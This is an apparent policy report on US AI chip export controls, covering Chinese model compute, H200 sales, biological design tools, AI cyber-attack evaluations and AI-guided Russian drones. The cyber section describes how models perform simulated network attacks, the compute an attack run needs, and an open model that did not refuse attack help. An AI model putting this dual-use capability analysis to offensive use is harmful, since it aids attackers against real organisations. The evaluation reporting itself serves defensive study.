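Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, is a better test of the 2023 limits because Tencent reported training it on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall just below them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites the notes Tencent published with the model and concludes that better software can overcome a control based on hardware thresholds.

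Tencent's published training script uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia's chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a method of sharing memory that Nvidia reserves for data-center products. These features narrow the possibilities to recent Nvidia data-center chips, but the H20, A100 and H100 all support them, so the only evidence that Tencent used H20s is its own statement.

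Gupta and colleagues also understate the handicap by putting the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. In the 16-bit arithmetic that dominates training, it reaches only about 15 percent. Tencent reported training Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion parameters for each token, on about 7 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4,700 H20s running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, compared with about 700 H100s. Tencent, one of China's richest companies, could pay for the extra chips, but a university or start-up might not have been able to.

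The United States began requiring a license for H20 exports to China in April 2025. Months later, Chinese officials discouraged the country's leading technology firms from using the chip and banned some purchases, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*.

### Models on Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei describes training a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend processors at 30 percent of their peak speed. By its own comparison, the results are similar to DeepSeek-R1's. Huawei chose the model's dimensions largely by simulation, to avoid expensive experiments on real hardware. The training run shows that large-scale training on Ascend chips is possible.

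Few other developers followed at first. In December 2025 Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia chips for training, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). People familiar with the market considered domestic chips better suited to inference.

DeepSeek has since adapted V4, which it previewed in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its processors did some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. How much of the training they did is unclear. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a separate project, not run by DeepSeek, that used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. It covered only post-training, the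 last stage, which takes less compute. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) notes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training.

A full training run by DeepSeek itself would be stronger evidence. The Chinese outlet *STAR Market Daily* reported on 3 November 2026 that the company plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. The report relies on unnamed industry sources, and the plan could be delayed.

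Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. In their view, each company supplies what the other lacks, since DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei lacks a leading laboratory to prove its chips. They also found signs of manufacturing trouble. Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in many versions, with different core counts and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the parts meet the full specification. Even a chip good enough to train DeepSeek's V5 would not end the company's compute shortage if Huawei could make only a limited number.

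### The lag in models and the gap in compute

DeepSeek says V4 trails the best models by about three to six months in reasoning. V4's strongest version did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and slightly worse than their successors. On DeepSeek's internal test of agent tasks, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models in general lag by about four months.

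Compute is far less evenly distributed. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify and China about 15 percent. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and secretive Chinese systems are especially easy to miss. Figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, also imply a wide gap. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. That projected level is therefore not much above the equivalent of 350,000 H200s, about a fifth of the number of comparable chips that IAPS assumes American customers bought in the previous year alone.

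The two measurements are hard to reconcile. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a four-month lag means a gap of only about 2.5-fold. But V4's larger version, V4-Pro, used 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what Grok 4 had used nine months earlier. At 15-fold a year, a fiftyfold gap would mean a lag of almost a year and a half.

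Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their compute alone would predict. Unusually efficient methods or distillation from American models would explain this. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on them. American companies may hold back their best models for months, which would make the true lag longer than a comparison of released models suggests.

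DeepSeek's pre-training compute has grown slowly by the standards of frontier developers. V4-Pro used about three times as much as V3 had 16 months earlier, or a little over twofold growth a year. DeepSeek may have preferred to use its chips for other things, such as reinforcement learning and serving users, but the slow growth is also consistent with a chip shortage.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the network design behind the company's V3 model could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The design's maximum doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek would otherwise have bought. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in a 2024 interview that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

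### H200 sales

Since January 2026, the supply of Nvidia chips has depended on Beijing as well as Washington. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia had delivered none, because the buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

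Deliveries then picked up. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* reports that Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s in August, for use only in Hong Kong, and that the American limit is 100,000 per company. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. China had let some through, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

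On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but did not disclose the H200's share.

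IAPS had expected much larger deliveries. It calculated that the January rule's cap would allow about 890,000 chips. It estimated that DeepSeek would match xAI's Colossus 2 data center, as it stood in March 2026, with 280,000 H200s, and could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000. The user estimate implies about five times as many users per chip as the earlier example of heavy use, so IAPS probably assumed shorter or less frequent answers.

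The table shows what different numbers of H200s could do in 90 days of 16-bit training at 40 percent of peak speed, if one developer had them all. The 200,000 figure is the ceiling on Beijing's approvals that the news site The Information reported in July.

| H200s | Where the number comes from | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of V4-Pro's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Delivered to one company | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
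| 200,000 | Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63 |
| 600,000 | Held in Hong Kong in November | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 190 |
| 890,000 | American cap, as estimated by IAPS | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 280 |

A shipment of 10,000 H200s, the smallest of these numbers, would let one company repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about four weeks, but it would make little difference to China's AI industry as a whole.

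Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

### The dispute over effectiveness

Gupta and colleagues argue that hardware-centric controls are futile because Chinese developers combine stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips with better software, and because Nvidia responds to each new threshold by releasing a chip just below it. In a more recent example, CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The orders total more than $35 billion at list prices.

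Other critics worry about Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and others in the Trump administration argued that selling American chips would weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. In 2026, China kept promoting domestic chips and turned away most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell, which also counts against the argument. The critics can answer that after four years of controls, Beijing had already decided not to depend on American suppliers, so the 2026 offer came too late.

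Defenders reply that the controls were never likely to prevent every good model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called American chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial. On this view, the controls limit how much developers can try, how many customers they can serve and how quickly they can scale up.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute. DeepSeek tested its ideas for V3 mostly on small models before committing to one full-scale run, and Huawei replaced experiments with simulation. But developers everywhere try to save compute in these ways, so the methods alone don't prove a shortage. Prices are better evidence that companies want more capacity than they can get. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, in mainland China, about three times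 its price a year earlier, though Beijing's limits on imports also pushed that price up. DeepSeek's training compute has grown about half as fast as that of frontier models.

Much of the disagreement comes from judging the controls by different aims. The controls failed if they were meant to keep Chinese developers from building a model as capable as V3. But if the aim was to keep those developers behind, a strong Chinese model released some months after an American one could still count as success, depending on how much shorter the delay would have been without the controls.

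Nobody can directly measure how much the controls affected AI developers. The rules changed almost every year, and companies bought extra chips before each change, so the models of 2024 and 2025 partly reflect purchases made under looser rules. Smuggling and rental weakened the controls by an unknown amount, while Beijing's own restrictions added to the shortage. Some of DeepSeek's efficient methods may exist only because chips were scarce, or its engineers might have developed them anyway to save money.

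The French developer Mistral can buy any chip it can afford and still does not lead the field, so unrestricted access would not have guaranteed Chinese companies a place at the frontier. But Mistral has less money than Alibaba or ByteDance and a smaller home market, so its record is weak evidence of how Chinese companies would have done without the controls.

Gupta and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the US government would identify uses of AI that endanger the public, set benchmarks for them and train models on restricted hardware to see how far a foreign developer could get. The Stanford researchers put a similar question to weapons engineers in 1995. The test would supply the minimum compute figures that the chip rules lack, but it would not show what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

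### Language models and other subfields

There is little evidence, most of it indirect, that the controls have affected language models more than other kinds of AI. The complaints about chips come from companies that build language models, but those are also the companies that reporters ask. Gupta and colleagues give two examples from outside language. Tencent ran experiments for its image generator HunyuanDiT on A100s, which have needed a license since 2022, and a related research team used eight H100s for GameGen-X, a model that generates video of game worlds.

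A team that needs only eight chips can rent them, use old stock or buy them on the unofficial market, where a high price per chip matters less to a small project. Neither example shows whether the controls delayed the work or made it worse.

In training records, the median robotic manipulation model of 2023 to mid-2025 took 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H20s running at 40 percent of their peak could complete in about four months. V4-Pro's pre-training would take the same chips 52 years. If the controls work as their defenders say, they should affect leading language models greatly and most robotics only slightly. This prediction is based on compute needs, not on an observed difference.

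BGR reports that BYD's driver-assistance systems run on the company's own processors and that a Chinese maker of driverless vans has deployed 25,000 vehicles with domestic chips. This is limited evidence about the hardware used for inference, and there is little here about training hardware, because the chips in these vehicles run models that have already been trained.

Language models can also leave a company's other AI subfields short of chips. Tencent and ByteDance build language models, video generators and recommender systems, and their teams may have to compete for the same chips. DeepSeek's V4 did not handle images or video at its launch, according to an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. DeepSeek may have left them out to save compute for language, or because it cared less about them.

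## Biological and cyber capabilities

The Bureau of Industry and Security cites biological weapons and cyberattacks among its reasons for restricting AI chips. Compute appears to matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because the best results in cyberattacks have come from the leading general models. In biology, some of the tools that worry specialists are small, and misusing them would also require data and laboratory skill.

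### Chatbots and biological design tools

AI could contribute to a biological weapon in two ways. A chatbot can explain published methods and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool can help design the molecules themselves. For example, a user might enter the part of a protein that a drug should attach to and receive the sequence of a new protein that should bind there. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* calls chatbots "barrier-lowering" because they give more people access to existing knowledge, and design tools "capability-raising" because they help skilled users do things they couldn't do before. John Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that design tools may pose the greater danger and will probably need their own policies, partly because a compute threshold may fail to identify the risky ones.

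Biological design tools usually need far less compute than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, estimates that biological models took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP to train, based on those whose developers have published enough information. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could finish the smallest of these training runs in about four minutes. Epoch AI also finds that the leading protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, take about ten times as much compute to train as the leading specialized protein models, such as AlphaFold.

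The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in July 2026 that general AI agents may reduce the expertise a person needs to operate a specialized tool. That person could query a large model over the internet and run the small tool on one machine, without needing many chips of their own.

### The threshold of 10²³ operations

The executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. Both thresholds would apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The reports had to cover cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous abilities.

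The order did not explain the lower figure. The most likely reason is that biological models were all too small to reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models, and the largest took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 1 percent of that threshold. More than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold. The drafters may also have thought that a model specialized in biology becomes dangerous with less compute than one trained on biology among many other subjects.

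Both thresholds were close to the largest training runs of their day. The general threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and the biological one was about a sixth of the largest run that Epoch AI found. The order did not tie either figure to the compute that a dangerous ability requires.

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap in China trained the largest model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters. They used 768 Nvidia A100s between January and June 2023. An American reporting rule would not have covered them. Exporting A100s to China had required a license since October 2022, but the developers could have bought theirs earlier or rented them. The cluster had a combined TPP of about 3.8 million, less than a third of the November 2026 limit for data centers abroad.

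The order also left a gap by covering only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. A language model trained with 10²⁵ operations is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its developer could have included all of these sequences and still trained mostly on text. That model might match or exceed a smaller biological model at biological tasks, but the developer would not have had to report it. Meta's Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10²³ operations, partly on protein and gene databases, but it probably fell outside the biological threshold because those databases were not its primary training data.

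Small models were also exempt, including some very capable ones. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 percent of the compute threshold. ESM-2, the protein model that other developers most often build on, was below the threshold too. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those are based on ESM-2.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed a threshold based on both compute and training data. Regulators would start with models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute, such as more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can access. The largest biological model at the time had used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so in practice the proposal would have depended on officials' judgment of which data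 are sensitive.

A chip limit based on 10²³ operations would be very strict, since one server with eight H100s could perform that many in a year. To keep a customer from performing them in 90 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to cut the data center limit from 12 million TPP to about 500,000, or 33 H100s. The lower limit would also block projects such as Nvidia's robot model GR00T-N1.5, which took almost 6 × 10²³ operations.

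### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to measure the risk of individual tools directly in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They collected 1,131 tools from published papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches, and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They judged that 367 might be at the leading edge and chose 57 of those to represent a range of tasks and designs. They then gave each of the 57 a single score based on which of its abilities someone could misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it.

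RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, 61.5 percent of the red tools (8 of 13) were fully open source. However, availability was part of the score, so an open tool would tend to rank higher than a closed one with the same abilities.

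The published results do not show whether risk rises with compute. Zakaria's list of criteria does not include training compute, and the team withheld the names of the 57 tools, so outsiders cannot look up how much compute each one took. Zakaria says that many design tools need only modest compute and open data, and often escape controls on hardware. Some of the red tools therefore probably took little compute to train, but larger models could still score higher on average. The team could test this by publishing a rough compute figure beside each score, without naming the tool.

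*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a short paper from a research contest, reports that protein engineering was the category with the most tools in need of immediate action. Protein engineering is also one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database, so it may simply have had more tools to flag. The category is a poor guide to compute because it includes both very small models and some of the largest in biology.

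### Data as a constraint

Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. Only a small share of the models in its database have a compute estimate, so the database can't be used to test this directly, but the state of the data makes the conclusion plausible.

Raw protein sequences are plentiful. When Epoch AI counted them in early 2024, the largest training runs had used only about a tenth of the public supply. Data on protein structure and function is much scarcer. The Protein Data Bank, the most common training source for models in the 2026 database, held about 213,000 structures and had grown by 6.5 percent in a year, because determining each structure takes slow experimental work. AI has predicted hundreds of millions more structures, but those predictions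 depend on the measured ones. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes data on biological function as a remaining barrier to better models. A developer with more chips can train longer on raw sequences but still lacks experimental data on structure and function.

Some developers use this dependence on data as a safeguard. Evo 2 and the open-weight version of ESM3, for example, were trained without certain viral and other pathogen sequences. Epoch AI warns that this safeguard is weak once the weights are public, since fine-tuning can restore a missing ability. This fine-tuning takes little compute, so the protection depends on who has the data. Only 3.2 percent of the models in the database had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were leading language models.

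### A laboratory trial with novices

A biological design on a computer can cause harm only after someone produces it, which takes practical skill. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, the US National Academies found that AI currently helps most with ideas and design, while laboratory testing remains a major bottleneck. In a demonstration that Zakaria cites, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, but they had to produce the viruses in a laboratory to find out whether the designs worked.

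Chatbots have the knowledge to coach users, which might make up for a lack of skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models exceeded its PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60 percent. But a person who receives a correct answer may still fail to put it into practice.

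*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly gave 153 novices either access to language models or only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together represented the lab work of producing a virus. Independent judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which group each participant was in.

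Four of the 77 participants with access to language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest lead in growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with a model also tended to get further through a task before failing.

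So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The pooled interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Trained biologists might get more out of a chatbot than novices do, and the trial did not test design tools. Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer.

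The group with language models had access to models from some of the largest training runs of the time, but 73 of its 77 members still did not complete the sequence. Their failure was not due to a shortage of compute. They also didn't need chips of their own, so limiting chip sales would have affected them only by preventing someone else from training the models.

Other studies point to a larger effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone can, though larger studies need to confirm this. Benchmarks test what a model knows, while the trial tested what people managed to do with that knowledge, so the two kinds of result can both be right. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found that the studies then available did not support the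 common fears about AI and biological weapons, but models have improved a great deal since.

### Cyberattacks in simulation

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model can carry out the steps itself instead of coaching a person through them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two ways AISI measures this ability. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as analyzing an unfamiliar program, at levels from technically trained beginner to expert with more than ten years of experience. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

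Scores on these tests have risen quickly. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. In December of that year, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that progress was not confined to one company's models.

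These results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected organization. The ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real attacker who set off that many might be shut out after a few steps.

Compute probably explains part of the jumps, but nobody outside the companies can say how much, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of either model. A link is likely because the best results keep coming from leading general language models, the most compute-intensive kind of AI. An attack draws on many general abilities, such as reading code, planning and recovering from mistakes, and these have improved as developers trained larger models with better methods.

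### The lag of open-weight models

AISI also tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The table shows which closed models they resembled and what a long run on a range cost at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
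| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | – | – | About $85 |

AISI summarizes the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so its lag in long attacks was more than seven months. The narrow tasks give firmer evidence than the cyber ranges because there were 70 tasks and only a few ranges, although just eight of the tasks were at the expert level. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

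The lag could grow again. Neither Chinese model matched the jumps of April 2026, and AISI says its results do not predict whether later open models will. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an early indication. It measured how far models could get toward exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

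The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the answers of American models, the result could depend on which requests those models answered. Developers of closed models try to block requests for working attacks, so a distilled model's training data might include many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploitation. A shortage of compute could produce the same gap, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

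The lag is the time defenders have to repair their systems before others can use the same capabilities without safeguards. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of the open models, and Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

No one knows how much of the lag comes from chip controls. Repeating V4-Pro's pre-training in 16-bit arithmetic would take a data center at the November 2026 limit about a year. A developer with only one such data center could therefore still reach this level of cyber skill, but later than DeepSeek did, and perhaps after defenders had caught up. Other buyers can skip the training because DeepSeek has published the weights.

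### The compute needed to run an attack

A model needs compute during an attack as well as during training. AISI researchers reported in March 2026 that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59 percent, and that the gains had not leveled off. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only the money for a longer run.

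Extra tokens do not remove every obstacle. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to follow a plan for so long. On the narrow tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task left each open model level with the same closed models as before. Larger budgets therefore seem to help weaker and stronger models alike, without closing the gap between them.

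One attack takes little compute compared with training. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so processing 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its pre-training compute. The model's 1.6 trillion parameters fill 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. Two servers with eight H200s each could hold them, and these servers have about 2 percent of the TPP that the November 2026 rule allows. At a tenth of peak speed, a data center at the limit could complete about 660 runs of 100 million tokens a day. The rule could restrict a campaign against many thousands of targets at once, but not a group that picks its targets carefully.

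### Smaller models

AISI's comparison covers only the leading open-weight models, so it does not show how much cyber skill a much smaller model could have. In April 2026 the security company AISLE tested small open models on software flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models it tested, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, recognized a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD when given the relevant piece of code. Training a model of that size, even on 10 trillion tokens of text, would take a data center at the limit just over a week.

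This was a much easier test than the one Mythos Preview had passed. AISLE had picked out the code that contained the flaw, while an attacker usually has to search a large program without knowing whether a flaw exists. AISLE also sells security software built around AI models, so it benefits if customers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Still, the result suggests that some parts of an attack need little compute, and that an attacker who divides the work well could use a small model for them. Carrying out a long attack without help still seems to require a large model.

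The two fields also differ in whom a compute limit has to stop. In cyber, only a few companies can train a leading general model, so officials can target them. But if one of them publishes its weights, every attacker can use the model. In biology, universities train most of the publicly documented models, and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries, many of which face no chip restrictions at all. A limit strict enough to affect those groups would have to apply to as little as a handful of servers, and a developer could still fine-tune a published protein model with less.

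## Military AI systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the chip controls mainly by citing military uses of AI, which run on hardware of very different sizes. Software that guides a drone has to fit on a board smaller than a credit card. A command post can analyze images and radio signals on a server or two. Planning with language models and simulating weapons can take up much of a data center. A chip threshold is less able to restrict computing that happens closer to the weapon. Developers may train a system on larger machines than the one that runs it, so the hardware used for training and the hardware used in the field both matter.

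### A champion drone trained on a gaming card

A drone that depends on a distant computer fails if jamming cuts the link, so designers have good reason to run its software on board. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flew using only its own sensors and processor. One neural network found the corners of the gates in each camera image. Other software combined these with motion sensor readings to estimate the drone's position on a stored map of the track. A second network, with only about 21,000 parameters, turned that estimate into thrust and rotation commands.

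The researchers trained it by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for approaching the next gate and keeping that gate in view. The 100 million simulated steps took 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to make the simulation more realistic, and trained for another 20 million steps. At its full 32-bit speed, the card could perform at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 50 minutes. A data center at the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP could do that in less than a second. These figures leave out the vision network and any failed experiments, but the gap is so large that including them would hardly matter.

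Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practice on the track. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion; four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, a two-time winner of an international cup; and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. Its best race time beat the fastest human time by half a second.

Combat is harder than racing. Swift had a map of the track, relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, and had not learned to recover from a crash. Eight of its ten defeats followed collisions. A weapon also has to find a target that may move or hide. The experiment is good evidence that fast, precise flight needs little compute, but much weaker evidence about how much compute target recognition needs.

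### The processor on board

Swift carried a Jetson TX2, one of Nvidia's small computing modules for robots. Nvidia's *Jetson Modules* lists its speed as 1.33 trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits gives a TPP of about 21. The Jetson Orin NX, a newer module that investigators have found in a Russian missile, is much faster. Nvidia (2026) advertises 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 16-gigabyte version, but that figure counts the shortcut of skipping zeros. The ordinary speed, which the US rules use, is 50 trillion, or 78 trillion in the module's fastest mode:

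TPP = 50 × 8 = 400, or 78 × 8 = 624

The license and notification tiers for data center chips begin at a TPP of 1,600.

| Module | Ordinary peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Percentage of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 1.33 (16-bit) | 21 | 1 |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 50 to 78 (8-bit) | 400 to 624 | 25 to 39 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 138 (8-bit) | 1,104 | 69 |
| Jetson Thor | About 1,035 (4-bit) | About 4,140 | 259 |

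The AGX Orin's speed comes from another Nvidia page. The figure for Thor, a module for humanoid robots, assumes that its ordinary speed is half of the 2,070 trillion operations per second that Nvidia's *Back to School* advertises for sparse matrices. A data center chip with Thor's TPP could need a license or a notification, depending on its performance density. But Thor is a robot module, so it falls under the exclusion for products not meant for data centers, which only applies below a TPP of 4,800. Thor's successor may exceed that limit, but a weapon that works with an Orin NX would not need the successor.

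### Russian drones and missiles

Russian weapons have contained Nvidia modules for several years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Jetson module in the Lancet-3, a drone that could seek and track objects by itself. In February 2025, Russia began using the V2U, an attack drone built around a Jetson Orin. The V2U probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, a response to Ukrainian jamming, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian intelligence described an upgraded Shahed drone with AI features in June 2025. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence identified a 16-gigabyte Orin NX in the new S-71M cruise missile,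 according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

The best-documented attack was in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation. Operators sent a Molniya drone toward a gas station, and onboard software selected the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on its approach and exploded, killing three people nearby. It was one of about six drones flying together, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators could read the unencrypted modules, which held terrain images and code listing the kinds of objects to attack, such as propane tanks.

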